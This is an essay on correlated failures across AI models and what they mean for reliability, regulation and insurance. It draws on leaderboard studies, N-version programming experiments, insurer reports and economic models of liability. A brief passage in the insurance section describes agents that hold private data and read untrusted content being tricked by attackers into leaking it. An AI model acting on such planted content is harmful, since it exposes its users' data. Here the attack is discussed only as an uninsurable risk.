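A hospital that can switch to the second model whenever the first fails would then have failures in 2.6% of cases instead of 5%. The backup prevents a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the failures, which is 95% for independent models but only 47.5% at a correlation of 0.5. The hospital also has to notice a failure before it can switch, and although it will notice an outage, it may miss a wrong dose in a discharge letter.

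Providers with separate data centres can have nearly independent outages. OpenAI's outages in July 2026 took up about 1.4% of the month. If two providers had that record and their outages were independent, each would be down for more than ten hours a month, but both would be down at once for about nine minutes. They would be down together for longer if they rented computers from the same company. Wrong answers are less likely to be independent than outages, because the models learn from much of the same text.

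### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. It uses data from two public leaderboards that give every model the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

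When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

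Buyers cannot always tell from the suppliers' names which models are alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

The researchers then estimated how much several features of a pair of models raise its agreement on wrong answers, holding the other features constant. The table gives the increases in percentage points. The last row sums their separate estimates for each model's accuracy and for the combination.

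| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same underlying architecture | Not measured | 7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 | 5.0 |

On Helm, the accuracy of two models matters far more to whether they fail together than whether the same company made them. A firm that buys the best model from each of two providers may therefore get less variety in failures than it expects. It still gets fewer errors, because two models that each fail 1% of the time can both fail in at most 1% of cases, however similar they are, compared with 2.6% in the example above.

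Kim and colleagues also tested what shared errors do to job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

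In a further simulation, each employer could hire one person, and human ratings showed which applicants were best. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies. A random mix of models had less correlated errors, but that didn't make up for the weaker models in it.

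### Hard questions or shared flaws

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models both handle 90% of cases without failing, and each fails on half of the remaining 10%, independently of the other. Each model then fails in 5% of all cases, and both fail in 2.5%. Their failures have a correlation of almost 0.5, even though the models share no flaw.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this in mind. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. The chance of a correct answer rises with

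**aθ + d,**

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Once the researchers allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. Some excess agreement remained on Hugging Face, where the models fell into groups that matched who had built them better than which subjects they were good at.

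This doesn't prove that the Helm models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the question as hard. OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and their similarity showed up only when other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For Helm, they conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right.

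A wrong dose harms the patient whether or not the case was hard, but the reason for the error affects the remedy. If some cases are hard for every model, buying from a second provider will not help with them, though sending them to a doctor might.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

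Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

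Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same ones. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They stressed that the result came from one small program, and that it meant only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never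 works.

Advocates of N-version programming objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Cost was another obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, but that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding-agent systems, running 23 models between them, wrote the interceptor program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. In 429 of a million cases, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

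Different agent systems often produced programs that failed in the same way. The researchers could compare 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, and in 87 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

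Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average would be about 173. The worst group of three failed 419 times, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that two of the three programs make.

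A broader test gave a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. The remaining programs had an average reliability across the problems of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a vote among five programs raised this to 0.91. The gain was only 44% of what independent failures would have given.

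When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved just 24% of the possible improvement. These groups still scored higher than mixed ones (0.94 compared with 0.91), presumably because a group from one strong model has no weak members.

Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but they counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same test, even if their wrong results differed. It is therefore unclear whether models are becoming more alike as they improve.

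### What ten opinions are worth

Correlated errors also make a crowd of models less useful than its size suggests. If N estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as the average of

**N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

independent estimates. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, used this formula to study AI agents that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten agents running the same small Llama model had an error correlation of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market they formed was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

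Across four small models from different developers, the correlation fell to 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, two models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones and four to 1.8, and adding more models can never raise the figure above 2.5. So if the larger commercial models are about as similar, requiring four suppliers instead of two would add little independence.

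Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, a late stage in which a model learns to favour the answers raters prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. These figures compare repeated runs of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes different providers' models alike. The test questions were built around popular misconceptions, which may also have made the models look more similar than they would on ordinary work.

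Larger models also seem to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

The 0.77 is hard to interpret because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faces the same outcomes. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered about 50% would have errors with a correlation close to 1, even if they shared no bias.

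If people adopt the errors of the models they consult, their judgements become less varied too. Spiro tested this on 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the models' influence closed 2.3% of the gap between the human and model forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

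The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after February 1, 2023, so people had only a few months to start relying on chatbots. Metaculus users forecast far better than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models. Doctors or programmers who are short of time might behave differently.

### The limits of shared training data

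Models trained on the same dataset can differ somewhat because training involves random choices. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that these differences help when an error comes from those choices, but not when the data lack the information needed to avoid it.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and a hospital has the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients. The chance that none of them has the condition is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, every model trained on these records may misjudge patients with the condition, however many models the hospital trains. To cut the chance of having no such patient in the records to 1%, the hospital needs about 4,600 records. In the worst case that the paper analyses, the amount of extra data needed grows with log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail together.

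Copying between models reduces variety further. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* found that models trained on the outputs of the same larger model share more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

### Choices that suit each user but not all of them

Each user may have good reason to pick the popular model even if varied models would serve users better as a group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the available candidate it ranks highest.

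The table uses made-up numbers for the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 71 | 74.5 |
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 70.5 | 71.5 |

The firm does better with the algorithm whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both use it and each gets 71. If both had kept their own recruiters, each would have got 71.5.

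Two conditions produce this result. First, the firm that hires second must benefit from an independent ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own recruiter, it can often take that recruiter's first choice, who is better on average when the two rankings disagree about the top candidate. Second, the candidates left after a more accurate rival hires must be worse. In the table, when a firm adopts the algorithm, a rival with its own recruiter loses one point, and a rival that already uses the algorithm loses 3.5 points. The adopter has no reason to count that loss, so it is an externality, and it arises without any attack or outage.

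The result holds only for some levels of accuracy. An algorithm that ranked the candidates almost perfectly would give both firms the best people available, and sharing it would be better for everyone. This fits the simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which employers did best with the most accurate models.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. If each firm does what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. The proof assumes that a given candidate is worth the same to every firm, and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues find the result reassuring, though losing up to half is still a lot. The bound also leaves out the harm from everyone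 failing at once, which is the main reason to consider a mandate for foundation models.

### Rules that require several suppliers

Existing European rules encourage variety more than they require it. In 2020, the EU recommended that each operator of a 5G phone network avoid depending heavily on one equipment maker and that each country keep a balance of suppliers. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, allows firms to plan for several technology vendors but does not require them to use more than one. The 2003 proposal to limit any operating system to half the computers in a critical industry would have been stricter.

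**Variety within a firm** gives the firm a backup but doesn't necessarily make the market more varied. If every firm uses the most popular model and keeps the second most popular in reserve, a fault in the main model still hits all of them at once, and they all switch to the same backup. **Variety across the market** reduces the number of firms that fail at once, but each firm still fails as often as before and has nothing to switch to. A rule therefore has to specify which of the two it is meant to achieve.

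Firms already have a reason to pay for a backup that protects them, so a mandate mainly affects firms for which a backup isn't worth the money. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. A backup that fails independently of the main model would save each firm an expected $990 a year, and one whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the main model's would save $495. If the correlated backup costs $5,000 a year to test and maintain, the mandate costs the firms about $4.5 million a year more than it saves them. It is worth imposing only if it prevents at least that much harm a year to other people, such as patients or the firms' customers.

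A different drawback of limiting market share is that it pushes some users onto a model they consider worse. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals use a model that fails on 5% of cases, and it fails both on the same cases. The limit moves one hospital to a model that fails on 8% of cases, and the two models' failures have a correlation of 0.5. The hospitals' average failure rate rises from 5% to 6.5%, while the rate at which both fail together drops from 5% to about 3.4%. The change is worthwhile only if the extra harm from both failing together is more than about 1.8 times the harm from a failure at one hospital. That may be true for an emergency department when patients have no other to go to, but probably not for a tool that summarises meetings.

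A second model also gives attackers another way in, because the firm has another set of access keys to protect and another supplier handling its data. As with the trust attacks described earlier, a flaw in either model could expose records that both can reach. The firm also needs software to switch between the models or compare their answers, and that software can fail. Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can make a system less reliable by adding components.

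Two models are more useful for catching errors when there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which compared the results of two separately written programs that controlled its wing flaps and slats. If the results differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

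The firm that drafts discharge letters could do something similar by having two models work out each dose and asking a doctor to decide when they disagree. Suppose each model gets 5% of doses wrong, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong dose 60% of the time, as on Helm. The doctor would have to check about 5.8% of the letters, and undetected errors would fall from 5% to about 1.6%. If the models were independent and never gave the same wrong dose, no errors would get through. Using two models helps even when they are quite similar, but it requires an available doctor, and the firm pays for both models on every letter.

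Because the benefit depends on how much the models' failures overlap, a rule that only requires multiple suppliers could make firms spend a lot for little protection. A regulator could instead ask firms in critical uses to show that their main and backup models fail on different cases. Kim and colleagues note that leaderboards already collect the data needed to compare models, and encourage leaderboards to track correlations. The comparison should use the firm's own work, since Jo and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the choice of questions and models.

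Such a test works for common errors but not for rare ones. If both models draft the same 3,000 letters and each makes a dangerous error in 5% of them, reviewers would expect to find about 8 letters that both got wrong if the errors were independent, and about 79 at a correlation of 0.5. If each makes such an error in only 0.1% of letters, they would expect almost none with independent errors and one or two at a correlation of 0.5, too few to tell the difference. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates required of software on which lives depend. For such uses, a regulator would have to rely on other safeguards, such as a doctor's check on every dose.

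## How insurers treat losses from a shared model

Insurance could encourage firms to use different models without a mandate. If an insurer charged more to cover firms that all rely on one popular model, each firm would pay for part of the risk it adds for the others. The insurer would have reason to charge more because one event could trigger claims on many of its policies at once, which is known as accumulation risk.

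### What sharing a model does to premiums

An insurer can promise to pay large losses because its customers rarely suffer them in the same year. Suppose it covers the 1,000 firms from the earlier example, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. It expects to pay an average of $1 million a year whether or not the firms share a model. But EU rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the firms fail independently, the insurer must be able to pay for about 19 failures in one year, or $1.9 million. If they all depend on one model and fail together, it must be able to pay $100 million.

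The insurer needs capital, which is money its investors could lose, to cover the gap between expected losses and the losses in a very bad year. Suppose investors want an extra 8% a year for taking that risk. The capital then costs $72,000 a year for independent firms (8% of $0.9 million) and $7.92 million for firms that share a model (8% of $99 million). Ignoring the insurer's other costs, the premium is $1,072 for each independent firm and $8,920 for each firm that shares a model. Many firms would rather go without insurance than pay $8,920 to cover an expected loss of $1,000.

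If the firms split equally among four models that fail independently, the insurer has to prepare for only one model failing, which costs $25 million. The premium falls to $2,920.

A firm that leaves the shared model may receive almost none of the saving it creates for its insurer. When one of the 1,000 firms switches to a separate model, the insurer needs $100,000 less capital, which saves $8,000 a year. If the insurer charges every firm the same premium, the firm that switched gets $8 of that and the other customers get the rest. The insurer could correct this by giving the whole discount to the firm that switched.

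To do so, it would have to know which model each customer depends on, and for what. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube explain in *Machine State of Mind* that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what for. Insurers can ask, but the answers soon go out of date, and customers often don't know themselves. Insurers also know little about the models. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, in Insurance Business, reports a concern that insurers without independent access to models will charge everyone extra for the uncertainty.

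Insurers could also be wrong to offer a discount for using a different provider. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where providers differ. Models from different companies often make the same errors, as the package names showed. If a court ruled that a common way of using AI was illegal, companies could also face claims whichever model they had used.

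### Which AI risks are insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen offer cover for AI, six are older kinds of policy (such as cyber and professional liability), and six are exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged from public material whether the insurer covers the threat, excludes it or leaves it unclear. They found no position in 969 cases. Of the other 461, 53% were covered, 28% unclear and 20% excluded.

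The study judges whether a risk is insurable by six criteria:

- The loss happens by chance.
- The insurer can estimate how likely and how large it is.
- Customers' losses are largely independent.
- The largest possible loss has a limit.
- Both sides can accept the premium.
- The customer does not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless because of the insurance.

Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers. The first contains threats that several insurers openly cover, such as hallucination, copyright claims and a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. The second contains threats that older policies neither clearly cover nor exclude, such as employees using AI tools without permission. The third contains threats that some insurers exclude, often while others cover them.

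The fourth tier contains three threats that fall outside ordinary private insurance. The first is an AI agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can send messages out, so an attacker can trick it into leaking the data. The remedy is to redesign the agent before insuring it. The second is a company exaggerating its use of AI to investors, and liability insurance has never covered deliberate falsehoods. Only the third, the dependence of many firms on a few foundation models, is a new problem for insurers.

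A model failure meets two of the criteria well, because it happens by chance and the customers don't cause it. But the losses aren't independent, and customers wouldn't pay a premium that reflected the worst case. Leung and colleagues call these the binding constraints. They also say the maximum loss has no limit, but this is less convincing for an insurer, because each policy caps the payout. The insurer in the example can't lose more than $100 million, however much harm the failure does. None of the products in the study covers losses that build up across many insurers.

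The first and fourth tiers are less distinct than the study suggests. Leung and colleagues rate hallucination as meeting the independence criterion, but a model can repeat the same hallucination to many users. An insurer that covers hallucination for many customers may therefore take on accumulation risk without listing it as such.

The percentages describe what insurers advertise, and the contracts may cover less. The study counts hallucination as covered if a product page mentions it, so Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper bound. They cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, which found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered gradual loss of accuracy, which caused no recorded incidents, and three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

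### Exclusions and policies for AI errors

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard AI exclusion to general liability policies, which cover harm a business does to others. The exclusion comes from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard insurance forms. It removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when generative AI causes them. If an AI-written discharge letter led a patient to take the wrong dose, the software firm could lose this cover for the injury, though another of its policies might pay.

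*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study of insurers' filings by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO's forms, according to the study, but insurers choose whether to add ISO's AI exclusion, and nobody has published how many do. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for some specialty policies, which applies to any use of AI and to lawsuits over what executives say about the insured company's AI.

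Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has backed guarantees of model performance since 2018. Two newer firms offer liability cover, Armilla up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million, according to Leung and colleagues. Limits like these protect an insurer against one very large claim, but not against many at once. If a single event led to full payouts on 1,000 policies of $25 million each, their insurers would owe $25 billion.

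Most policies don't mention AI. Romanosky and Robinson conclude that this leaves cover possible but makes disputes more likely. AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells an alternative to those policies, so it benefits if customers find them inadequate. But established insurers are also unclear about what is covered. In September 2026, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM listed an outage at a critical AI provider among four loss scenarios, each involving different policies, but did not say which policies would pay (Hinton, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, 2026).

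Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks. After NotPetya led to claims on policies not written with cyberattacks in mind, Lloyd's made its insurers state whether property policies covered cyber losses. CyberCube (2026) expects AI to follow a similar path. Clearer wording would prevent disputes like those over NotPetya, but losses from a shared model would still be correlated. Insurers that have to decide whether to cover these losses may well exclude them.

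Model providers also face limits on what they can insure. Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance did not cover all of an earlier $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### How large a loss to expect

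Firms that advise insurers disagree about whether a model failure could be a catastrophe for the industry. Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), warned in March 2026 that a critical flaw in one widely used model could trigger claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders. The warning appears in Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report written with MIT and Testudo, which sells AI liability cover. The report advises reinsurers to set aggregation limits, which restrict the total they pay for connected losses, according to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*. Insurers would then bear the rest of the loss, and could put similar limits in their own policies. If the insurer in the example capped its payments for one event at $20 million, each firm would recover $20,000 of its $100,000 loss.

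Guy Carpenter, another reinsurance broker, took a calmer view at an actuaries' conference in 2025. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports its argument that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that worries catastrophe modellers, because too few organisations relied on AI and too little of their revenue depended on it. CyberCube and another modelling company, Cyence, agreed at the time.

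CyberCube has since changed its emphasis. In April 2026, it described AI providers as possible shared points of failure if AI becomes core infrastructure, according to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses*. By September, Laux and colleagues wrote that thousands of organisations already rely on a handful of models. They say a shared model could cause losses through an outage, a flawed version, poisoned data or a withdrawal such as that of Fable 5, but they do not estimate how large any of these losses would be. CyberCube sells risk analysis to insurers, so it gains when they worry about a new risk, but so would a broker such as Guy Carpenter.

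Guy Carpenter's position is also more complicated than its 2025 argument suggests. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called an AI vendor a single point of failure for all its customers. *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) accepts that AI may create new single points of failure, but says an interruption would not necessarily cause a major accumulation of claims, because companies still use AI for a limited range of work. The two statements are compatible because a vendor's failure can affect all its customers without causing any of them large losses.

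For outages, the evidence so far supports Guy Carpenter's view. In an earlier study by Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, lost business made up 92% of insured costs in a long failure of a major cloud provider, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019), so the cost depends on how long customers have to stop work. OpenAI's outage of July 23, 2026 was shorter than the eight-hour waiting period in many policies, and most deployers could use another model while Fable 5 was withdrawn. CyberCube estimated that even the 15-hour AWS outage was only a moderate event for insurers. This could change as companies hand more of their work to agents that are hard to move to another model.

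Guy Carpenter's reasoning applies less well to errors. A model can give thousands of customers the same bad advice without any interruption in service, and the resulting claims may build up for months before anyone notices the pattern. This makes Gallagher Re's warning plausible, but there is little sign yet of such claims on a large scale. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that Romanosky and Robinson examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

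### Pools and catastrophe bonds

In a pool, insurers agree to share one another's losses. Suppose ten insurers each cover 100 of the 1,000 firms. When the shared model fails, each insurer owes $10 million, with or without a pool. Pooling helps if the losses fall unevenly, for example because the insurers' customers use different models. Leung and colleagues say that a pool addresses the lack of independence, but it can't do so if every member is exposed to the same failure. A pool could also save premiums for a bad year, though at $1 million a year it would need a century to collect $100 million. The members pay for the losses and recover the cost from their customers through later premiums.

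*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the leading AI companies. It would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents. This has an advantage over a pool of ordinary insurers because the companies that pay for a failure can also prevent it, so each would have a financial reason to object to a careless rival. But liability insurance covers only what the insured companies owe others, and AI providers' contracts already keep that amount small.

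A catastrophe bond brings in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up $100 million, say, and earn interest. If a defined event happens, the insurer keeps the money to pay claims. With a 1% chance of that event each year, investors might accept interest six percentage points above a safe rate. The bond would cost $6 million a year, or $6,000 per firm, compared with the premium of $8,920. Investors can accept a lower return than the insurer's own shareholders because the bond is a small part of what they own and a model failure is unrelated to the hurricanes and earthquakes covered by their other bonds. They would find the bond less attractive if it covered a failure large enough to bring down share prices too.

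The bond makes the premium more affordable, and the investors pay for the catastrophe. The event that triggers payment is hard to define. Leung and colleagues point out that no accepted measure of an AI failure tracks insured losses closely. A bond that paid after a 12-hour outage would have paid nothing for any of the outages in summer 2026. It would also pay nothing if a model stayed online and gave patients the wrong doses, so the insurer would bear those losses itself. Bonds that cover cyberattacks already exist, and Artemis notes that they may expose investors to AI risks that nobody had modelled when the investors bought them.

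### Government backstops

Under a government backstop, the state pays part of insurers' losses after an extreme event. The usual precedent is the American terrorism insurance programme, created after the September 2001 attacks. A government can borrow after the event, so nobody has to hold $99 million in capital for a failure that may never happen. This solves the price problem, but taxpayers bear the loss unless the government recovers it later, for example through a charge on all policies.

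Supporters argue that society loses more without one. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, and that the wider cost could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover and businesses turned away from AI (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) makes a related case and proposes four policies to build an American market for AI insurance. But slower adoption is not always a loss. A high premium that reflects the real risk of everyone failing together is supposed to lead some firms to give up a shared model.

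A backstop can weaken or even reverse that signal. The table shows the premium per firm in the earlier example under different rules, if the four separate models fail independently.

| Rule | All firms on one model | Firms split among four models |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $8,920 | $2,920 |
| Government pays 80% of every loss | $1,784 | $584 |
| Government pays everything above $20 million per event | $1,784 | $2,336 |
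| The same, but insurers pay a fee equal to the government's expected cost | $2,584 | $2,536 |

Without a backstop, splitting up among four models saves each firm $6,000 a year. If the government pays 80% of every loss, the saving falls to $1,200, which may be less than the cost of using a less popular model. Paying everything above $20 million protects insurers best against a catastrophe, but it encourages firms to share one model, which makes the catastrophe possible. Sharing becomes cheaper because the government covers $80 million of the one large failure, but only $5 million when one of the four models fails.

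A government backstop also gives insurers less reason to prevent failures. An insurer can demand that customers keep a tested fallback, or refuse to cover a provider with poor controls. In the example, a measure that halved the chance of the shared model failing would cut the insurer's expected claims by $500,000 a year without a backstop, but by only $100,000 if the government paid everything above $20 million. Leung and colleagues rank backstops as the structure most likely to encourage carelessness, and say that insurers should keep a substantial part of each loss.

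A fee helps because it makes firms that share a model pay for the larger cost they impose on the government. In the table, it removes the reward for sharing, though it restores only $48 of the original $6,000 saving. Setting the fee requires estimating how likely a failure is and how much it would cost. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government should make insurers price severe AI scenarios now, as it has long done for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Even a rough price would discourage sharing only if it differed between models, so the government would need to know which models each insurer's customers depend on.

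## Economic models of provider and deployer duties

If insurance premiums don't make firms pay for the risk of sharing a model, the law can require providers or deployers to invest in safety. The provider can correct an error for all its customers at once, but each deployer knows best what it uses the model for. Economic models differ on who should have the duty, mainly because they make different assumptions about how precautions interact and when the provider and deployer agree on a price.

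### Protection that depends on a neighbour

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied firms that can prevent their own failures but not failures that spread from other firms. Their main example is an airline that can screen the bags it checks in but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a transferred bag.

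Suppose each of two firms has a 20% chance of a failure that would cost it $1,000, and can prevent that failure for $185. An unprotected firm also has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss at the other firm. The table shows each firm's expected cost.

| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects itself | A $185, B $185 | A $285, B $200 |
| A does not | A $200, B $285 | A $280, B $280 |

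If B protects itself, A should too, because $185 is less than $200. If B does not, A is better off unprotected, because $280 is less than $285. Both outcomes are stable, so the firms can get stuck paying $280 each when they could be paying $185. If p is the chance of a firm's own failure, q the chance of one arriving from its neighbour and L the loss, protection is worth

**p × L × (1 − q)**

to a firm with an unprotected neighbour. That is $180 in the example, just below the price. A fine of slightly more than $5 for unprotected firms would therefore be enough to make both protect themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could also do it, by having its members refuse business from unprotected firms.

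The problem is worse on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers, protection is worth only $77 to an owner whose neighbours are all unprotected if the network has ten computers, and about $1 if it has 50.

These results depend on the assumption that a firm hit by two failures loses no more than a firm hit by one. This fits an aircraft, which a bomb can destroy only once, but a company can suffer several costly break-ins. If each failure cost $1,000, protection would be worth $200 to a firm whatever its neighbour did, and both firms would pay the $185. Neither would pay $250, even though protection would also save the neighbour an expected $100 and so be worth $300 in total. Making each firm liable for the losses it causes elsewhere would correct this, but someone would have to trace each loss to its source, which took many months of forensic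 work after the Lockerbie bombing.

In Kunreuther and Heal's account of interdependent security, a firm gains less from protecting itself when its neighbour is unprotected. The AI provider fits the neighbour's role better than another deployer does, because a failure at one deployer does not normally spread to others. A firm that drafts discharge letters, for example, gets less protection from checking its own software if the underlying AI model can still get a dose wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Kunreuther and Heal's firms are equals, whereas deployers depend on the provider much more than it depends on them.

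### Software vendors and their users

In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) studied a vendor and the users of its software. Users who don't install patches increase the risk for everyone else on the network, but patching takes time and money. Patching also doesn't prevent zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

August and Tunca compare three policies: making the vendor compensate users for losses from zero-day attacks, making it pay some or all of their patching costs, and making it meet a government security standard. The table shows how the policies perform in the long run, when the vendor can make its software more secure.

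| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can increase security investment and welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be the best version of this policy | Paying part of the cost is the best policy of the three if patching is fairly cheap, but ineffective if it is expensive |
| Security standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Worse than sharing patching costs if patching is fairly cheap |

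In the short run, when the vendor can't change the software, paying for losses does not help. Paying for patches helps if patching is expensive and zero-day attacks are rare, or if patching is cheap and the attacks are common.

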